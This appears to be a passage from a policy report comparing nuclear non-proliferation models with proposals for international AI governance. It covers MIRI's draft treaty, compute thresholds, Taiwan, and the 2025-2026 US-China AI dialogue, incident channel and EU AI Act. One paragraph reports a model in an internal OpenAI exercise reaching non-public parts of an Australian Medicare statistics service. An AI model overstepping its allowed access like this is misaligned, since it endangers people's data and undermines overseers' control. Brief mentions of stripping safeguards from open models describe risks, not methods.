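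O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be able to join. He also admits that his plan works best if private companies do most frontier development, since governments may be reluctant to regulate their own military projects or their national champions.

### A club of great powers

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes "NPT+", a plan in which a small club of major powers would keep advanced AI and prevent it from spreading to other countries. The members would agree on norms for using it themselves and compensate the countries that go without, possibly with access to AI services that run on the members' computers.

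The club would need every great power able to build the technology, which today means at least the United States and China. Members would not have to limit their own development or let inspectors into their laboratories. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this makes the club much easier to set up than a treaty that restrains its members. Watching goods cross borders is less intrusive than watching what happens inside a country. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth state to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

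Keeping the club together would be harder. The excluded countries would resent the cost of being left out, and companies inside the club would want to sell to them. Western governments replaced CoCom, their strict Cold War system of export controls, with a weaker one once the Soviet threat had gone. Powerful states are also tempted to overlook violations by their allies, as the United States did with Pakistan in the 1980s.

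The more serious limitation is that the club doesn't stop its members from racing each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation might be enough if the incentive to take risks falls as AI improves. That incentive fell with nuclear weapons once each superpower could retaliate after any attack. An extra warhead then added little, and the superpowers could agree to stop adding more. If a slightly better AI system is always worth more risk, keeping the technology from other countries only reduces the number of countries taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to choose between NPT+, limits that inspectors verify, and an international monopoly like the one the United States proposed in 1946.

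### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has written the most detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. It is also the draft closest to the popular argument that the United States and China can lead and other states will follow.

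The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, used about three times that much. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both present at the site. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a group that small would take so long to break the ban. At 8-bit precision and half its peak speed, it performs

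16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

so it would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

The threshold for approval is very low. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, as DeepSeek assumed, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $5,600 at this speed, or around $17,000 at the speed DeepSeek got from its chips. A university in Brazil or Poland could easily afford that but would need permission from Washington and Beijing.

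Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less meaningful each year, so the draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed.

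The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council and would pay for the treaty's regular budget. Either could veto any decision by the technical body. Together they could amend the treaty without other members' consent, whereas amendments to the NPT bind only the countries that ratify them. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the Council's unanimous approval, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for this.

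The main inducement for other countries to join is that they could keep AI chips and run existing models on them under inspection. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. If any country, member or not, seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Other members would agree not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first, and it would remain a possible target afterwards.

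Scher and colleagues don't believe the United States and China are enough on their own. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did. They expect a determined coalition led by the two to attract or suppress the rest. The nuclear record is better evidence that such a coalition can attract countries than that it can suppress them. Nearly every country joined the NPT, but four others built bombs, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that one such exception could be fatal with superintelligence.

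They cite the 2025 air strikes on Iran as a precedent for the use of force. The precedent is discouraging because inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes, and a government expecting an attack could copy a model's weights to another site much more easily than it could move uranium.

Researchers also disagree about whether great powers ever accept limits like these on themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers could ban biological weapons in the 1970s, for example, because they had nuclear ones, and even then the treaty had no inspections and the Soviet Union broke it. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and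 other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and to the START treaty of 1991.

The naval treaty is the better counterexample, since battleships were the most important weapons at sea. But it limited ships that rivals could count in harbour, and a ban on research would be much harder to verify. Japan also gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

MIRI's researchers accept that neither government is worried enough to sign yet. They outline a route that starts with joint declarations and information exchanges between the two countries, then moves to advance notice of large training runs, and only later to limits. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think an AI agreement like the NPT is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

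### Keeping AI from terrorists

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, use non-proliferation for a narrower purpose. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they leave the superpowers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and aim non-proliferation at terrorists and other rogue actors. They propose three measures:

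- governments would keep track of high-end chips and stop smugglers from supplying rogue actors
- governments would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft
- AI companies would build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens

Every government has an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, so governments need less inducement to join this plan than the others. It is also the easiest to start, because China and the United States could each do much of the work at home without trusting the other.

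It would still need both of them because of open-weight models. Protecting weights from theft achieves little if a developer in another country publishes the weights of an equally capable model a few months later, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, so the second and third measures depend heavily on what the Chinese government lets them release.

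### Could middle powers start without the superpowers?

In a coalition of middle powers, suppliers would set terms for the two largest AI powers, reversing the usual order. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could together refuse to supply chips, or the means of making them, to any country that trained models above an agreed limit, including the United States. Each member would gain a say in the rules and some protection from retaliation, since a superpower could punish one supplier more easily than four.

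Smaller states have organised themselves before, as Latin American governments did when they created their nuclear-free zone. But those governments were renouncing nuclear weapons they did not have, whereas chip suppliers would lose their largest customers under an embargo.

The United States could also retaliate. ASML and nearly every advanced chip factory rely on American technology, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their security. An embargo would also work slowly, because American companies would keep the millions of chips they already own and would still have some domestic production from TSMC, Intel and the memory maker Micron. Middle powers could more realistically use their position to bargain for seats in an agreement that the United States and China had already decided to make. France did something similar in the 1970s, when the other nuclear suppliers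 needed its participation enough to promise to decide only by consensus.

### Applying the nuclear rules to AI

The three nuclear rules would produce very different AI agreements from the same set of countries.

The NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state depends on what a country had built by a certain date. An AI version might recognise any state where a developer had trained a model with at least 10²⁴ FLOP before the end of 2026. The United States and China would qualify easily, and France would qualify through Mistral. So would the United Arab Emirates. A government institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

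6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Neither Falcon nor DeepSeek's V3 would meet a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, so China would have to qualify with a larger model. Drafters could add or remove a privileged state by changing this one number. They would also have to decide which state each model belongs to. For example, the institute that built Falcon trained it on chips rented from Amazon, and Google DeepMind's staff in London work for an American parent company.

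This rule does not count chipmaking, so the Netherlands would get no special status for ASML's machines, nor would Taiwan for TSMC's factories. If the treaty needed ratification by the United States, China and any forty other countries, the Netherlands could stay out and ASML could keep selling its machines.

The IAEA's rule would treat suppliers much better, because it counts the production of raw materials. If drafters counted chips and chipmaking equipment in the same way, a plausible top ten would be the United States, China, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. India and Israel would also have good claims. That list would leave four of the IAEA's regions without a member, and those regions might send Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Singapore. Russia has a technology seat at the IAEA but would have a regional seat here, and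 it might have to compete with Poland for it. With 22 elected members, the board would have 36 seats and no vetoes. The United States and China would have one vote each, which neither is likely to accept in a body that could restrict its own AI companies.

The test-ban rule lists every state with a reactor. The closest AI equivalent is a country with AI chips in public cloud centres, and the count cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* found 30. Each would have a veto over whether the treaty took effect. Suppose that every country on the list had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* of them ratified would be 0.95ⁿ:

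- 2 countries: 90 percent
- 10 countries: 60 percent
- 30 countries: 21 percent

Governments influence each other's decisions. An American signature would make a Japanese one more likely, for example. But any country with a veto can hold out for a better deal, which makes agreement less likely. Only 80 percent of the countries that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can take effect have done so.

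| | NPT rule | IAEA Board rule | Test-ban rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with a special role | Those that trained a large enough model by the cut-off date | About 14 technology and regional seats, plus 22 elected | About 30 countries with AI chips |
| Who could block it alone | The United States or China, before it takes effect | Nobody, on most decisions | Any listed country, before it takes effect |
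| Position of chip suppliers | No special role | Seats for the most advanced | A veto if listed |
| Position of Taiwan | Could not ratify in most countries' eyes | No seat | If listed, the treaty might never take effect |

Either the NPT's or the IAEA's entry-into-force rule could work for an AI agreement, depending on its purpose. The NPT's rule allows a quick start but leaves suppliers free to undermine the agreement. The IAEA's rule brings suppliers in and suits a body that inspects and sets standards, as long as the two largest powers have already agreed on limits for themselves. The test-ban treaty's rule protects every country from being bound while a competitor is not, but it would probably result in no treaty.

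### Taiwan

None of these rules provides for Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations and which China would not accept as a party to a treaty. China would probably say that its own signature covered the island, but it could not send inspectors into TSMC's factories there.

This problem arose after the nuclear treaties had begun. The government in Taipei ratified the NPT in January 1970, while it still held China's seat at the UN. It has said it will continue to observe the treaty, and the IAEA inspects its reactors under a three-way agreement with the United States. American leverage made this arrangement stronger than its written terms. Taiwan depended on the United States for its security and much of its nuclear technology, and Washington forced it to shut down secret weapons work in the 1970s and again in 1988.

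Scher and colleagues suggest the same approach for chips, with Taiwan declaring itself bound by the AI agreement and accepting inspections without signing. The World Trade Organization offers another model. It admits customs territories as well as states, and Taiwan joined as one in January 2002, three weeks after China. An AI agreement could likewise admit territories that make chips, if Beijing were willing to accept Taiwan's membership on those terms again.

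Either arrangement could get inspectors into the factories. Giving Taiwan a say is harder, but it matters because MIRI's draft would require both the United States and China to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, so China could stop ASML from sending new machines to TSMC. Without a special exemption, Taiwan would be even worse off as a non-member, since members would normally refuse to sell it the equipment at all. It is hard to see why Taiwan would volunteer to put its most important industry partly under the control of the government that claims its territory.

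### The Chatham House objection

Some nuclear policy specialists think these proposals copy the wrong model. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that governments created the nuclear regime because they had seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas there was no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a comparable catastrophe. They also point out that nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. AI is mostly software with countless uses, so they doubt that anyone could contain it, especially as more of it becomes open source. They would prefer a regulator that approves AI products as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and an international body that gathers evidence, like the UN's climate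 panel.

Belfield replies that the major governments already agree to a surprising extent that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that independent tests of each new model will show how far they are right. That reply has held up fairly well, since American and British government testers now measure how far a model can get in a cyberattack, which nobody did routinely when Afina and Lewis wrote. Such tests can show that a particular model is dangerous, but they don't settle whether a future one could threaten humanity.

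On containment, Belfield grants that a finished model is intangible but points out that training one takes enormous amounts of hardware and electricity, which inspectors can monitor as they monitor uranium enrichment. O'Keefe concedes more, calling the comparison between chips and enriched uranium imperfect because chips have many more harmless uses, and noting that nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI will probably be harder to monitor than nuclear technology, except possibly for the chips.

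Afina and Lewis are right about models that already exist, which affects how many countries an agreement needs. An agreement to control training can start with the few countries that train frontier models or supply the chips. Scher and colleagues warn that if somebody trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. If the developer has also published the weights, the agreement would need the cooperation of every country with a server that can run the model.

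## The AI talks of 2025 and 2026: who is at the table

No government has proposed anything as strict as the draft treaties. Official talks on AI have so far produced a dialogue, a planned alert channel and a series of declarations, none of which limits which AI models anyone may train. The European Union has a law that puts obligations on developers, but wrote it without the United States or China.

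### The US-China agreement of September 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but never held a second round. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. When President Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they planned a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, they seem to have left hard questions, including AI and advanced chips, out of the board's scope.

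AI returned to the agenda in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent wanted to increase transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

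The officials in charge of the AI talks are the ones who negotiate tariffs, whereas the United States negotiated the NPT through a dedicated arms-control agency. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms-control department, but Washington has no single equivalent, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) points out. Trade officials have the advantage of meeting often, but there is a risk that they will use AI safety as a bargaining chip in negotiations over soybeans and rare earths.

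The two governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September in slightly different words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur by November. China called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and said the exchange would occur in November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the dialogue isn't specifically about machines smarter than humans, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban.

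The governments also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Two months later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

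The reporting threshold matters for incidents like one in June 2026, when a model in an internal OpenAI exercise got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The US government might consider such an incident too minor to report, while the Chinese government might want to know about any model that enters a foreign government's systems. Australia, the country affected, isn't part of the channel.

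Some Chinese participants want firmer rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on a person involved in the negotiations. It suggests that at the November exchange the two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. It also suggests giving more countries a say. Bessent instead expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

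It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date. Bessent had said that the leaders' summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and AI came up there, so the governments may count that conversation as the exchange. But a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), from 24 November, still described the exchange as set for that month. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have reported a separate session.

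### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump then told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

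Bessent described a more specific result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses its next target, while the second would let the drone choose alone once a person had ordered the operation. Neither version specifies how much a person must do, and an officer who approves a long list of machine-chosen targets in a minute is arguably involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

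The United States and China had declined to endorse a similar pledge in February 2026, at a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Of the 85 countries there, 35 endorsed non-binding principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The two governments may find such a promise easier to make to each other than to 83 others, or easier to make if it is unwritten.

Trump also used his APEC speech to reject international rules, vowing to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, a technology he called "almost completely good", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). He said separately that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress the technology. This position doesn't rule out minimum guardrails between two countries, but it leaves very little room for what they could contain. The Business Times'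 *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, while Xi was urging safeguards.

### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident or a misreading is less likely to start a fight. She thinks it is a mistake to judge the September agreement as arms control. It doesn't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and neither side can verify or enforce it.

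The Cold War had both kinds of agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Neither agreement reduced their nuclear arsenals. The 1971 promise is the closer precedent for the AI channel, although people more often compare the channel to the hotline.

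An AI alert is harder to send than a nuclear one, because an army knows when it has lost control of a bomb, while a government may not learn about a runaway AI model until its developer reports it, possibly weeks later. The government receiving the alert also has to believe it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who belong to an unofficial US-China expert dialogue, have both written about this problem. An AI system might attack a nuclear command network because of a fault, and the victim could have only minutes to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start cyberattacks on such networks. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since otherwise the two countries could use the phrase for very different practices.

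A hotline also fails if nobody answers it, as in February 2023, when Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected Chinese spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. At the September summit, the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but a new line would have the same weakness unless Xi told his officers to use it.

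Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that militaries adopt new technology so slowly that a rule agreed now would stay relevant for years, even though the models change within months. Governments also find it fairly easy to say that no algorithm should launch a nuclear weapon, though they have not yet formally committed to this.

The hotline came five years before the NPT, so confidence-building can precede a treaty, but the sequence is weak evidence that one leads to the other. The NPT became possible when the United States gave up its plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, a decision unrelated to the hotline.

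### The United Nations, China's proposal and the summits

Most countries can take part only in the wider talks, where nearly every government is welcome and almost nothing is binding.

| Initiative | Who takes part | Who has refused | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, approved by 117 states | The United States and Paraguay voted against the members | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to every UN member | The United States rejects UN governance of AI | Nothing |
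| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, which proposed it and invited others | The United States opposes Chinese influence in such bodies | The 2025 proposal set no limits on models |
| AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | From 28 countries to more than 80 | The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris | Nothing |
| Manchester Compact | Britain hopes for the G20 | Nobody yet, since there is no text to sign | Not settled |

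The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, without a vote. The panel's members serve as individuals, with at most two from any country, and write an annual report that must not prescribe policy. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies and others, and ends with a summary by its chairs. It is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Both the panel and the Dialogue cover only civilian AI, so they can't address the question of human control that Trump and Xi discussed.

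A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach", a strong reaction to a body that can only write reports. The United States could not stop the panel, and two Americans sit on it, so the main harm from American opposition is that the government most able to act on the panel's findings has already dismissed them.

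China has taken the opposite approach. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Three days earlier, the White House had published a plan to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Chinese diplomats presented Li's proposal to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany. It focused on sharing technology and helping poorer countries build capacity. Such an organisation could win China friends and customers without restricting any Chinese developer.

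The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The later summits drew more countries, and their joint texts put less emphasis on danger. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments, including China's and India's, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. The British government said the text didn't do enough on national security or offer enough practical clarity on global governance. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration. It was voluntary, so the United States could easily endorse it even though Kratsios repeated in New Delhi that Washington totally rejected global governance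 of AI.

Britain now wants to try again through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a reasonable place to start because it includes the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea. The Netherlands is represented only through the EU unless the host invites it, and Taiwan isn't represented at all. The group works by consensus, so Trump could reject the compact as he rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen.

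### Europe's rules for developers

The EU has no part in the US-China dialogue, but it has legal power over most of the companies the dialogue is about. Its AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025, new models have had to come with technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A developer outside Europe usually has to appoint a representative there.

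Stricter rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold or of knowing that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software, but not these obligations.

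A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that refuse the code must still comply with the Act.

The code is much more precise about incidents than the United States and China have been. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. So the EU could in principle learn about an accident at an American laboratory before China does.

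But the Act reaches developers only through what they sell. It exempts military and national-security uses, and it gives Europe little power over a model that a company develops and uses only in its own laboratory in California. A developer can also choose not to release a model in Europe. The Act would be hard to enforce against a company like DeepSeek, because the company gives its models away.

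Europe had to wait for the states that drafted the NPT to offer it terms on inspection. With AI, it set rules first, and companies that want European customers have mostly complied. Control over access to a market of 450 million people gives Europe a say in how companies test and document their models, but not in whether the United States and China race each other to develop AI.

### What other countries ask for

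India objected in 1968 that the NPT would restrict countries without the bomb and leave the nuclear powers free to build more. On AI, it mainly wants access. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit, said at the meeting that governance is also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South", which he described as short of computing power, talent, data and money. A year later the New Delhi declaration welcomed a voluntary charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which is close to the opposite of non-proliferation.

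The BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, took a similar position at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted global governance of AI to reduce risks but also to "address the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South". China signed that statement, and gives up little by doing so while its companies publish their models. Such countries ask for a share in decisions as well as technology, so many of them prefer the UN to a small group of states.

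Richer countries other than the United States and China worry more about dependence. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies so they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and the largest cloud companies. Canada has good researchers and a respected model developer, Cohere, but it relies heavily on American chips.

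Non-nuclear states also asked for technology in the 1960s, and the superpowers found it their easiest concession. A similar bargain looks possible for AI, in which states accept limits in return for access to models and computing power. But a government can already download a capable AI model without promising anything, whereas a country that wanted a reactor in 1968 had to get it from one of a few suppliers. The United States and its allies can still withhold only computing power, and they have been competing to sell it.

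### Do the conditions of the 1960s hold?

Boudreaux and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argue that between the failed plan of 1946 and the NPT, the superpowers became vulnerable to each other and both came to want to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

The United States and China are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, but neither can threaten the other to a comparable degree with AI. China's lag only partly explains this. In 1967 the United States had more than three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but that lead was no longer worth much, because a fraction of the Soviet arsenal could destroy American cities. By contrast, American leaders think a lead in AI is worth having. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous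 Chinese models. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

China can hurt the United States in other ways, for example by withholding rare earths, and an accident with either country's models could harm both. This shared risk explains the incident channel, because it gives the leading country a reason to exchange warnings. But it doesn't give that country a reason to stop as long as it expects to gain more from its lead than it risks in an accident.

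The second condition holds only in part. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep nuclear weapons from third countries, above all West Germany. Today the United States mainly wants to keep advanced chips from China, the country it would have to reach an agreement with, and it sells them to the Gulf states. China has so far limited hardly anyone. It objects to the use of AI safety as a pretext for technological barriers, and its companies give away the weights of some of the world's best models.

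The two governments do agree on some narrower dangers. In its account of the September meeting, China referred to working together to "prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Neither government wants an algorithm to start a nuclear war or terrorists to have a model that can help build a weapon. Trump and Xi's agreements so far concern dangers of this kind.

Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation rests largely on one treaty, and their conditions might not be necessary for every agreement. Those conditions also took about twenty years to develop in the nuclear case, and AI is changing much faster. A serious accident could persuade both governments that the race itself is the threat. On the spread of the technology, an earlier sign would be how Beijing uses its proposed approval system for sharing frontier models abroad. If it began to refuse some open-source releases instead of approving them automatically,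 China would show for the first time that it wanted to keep powerful AI from other countries.
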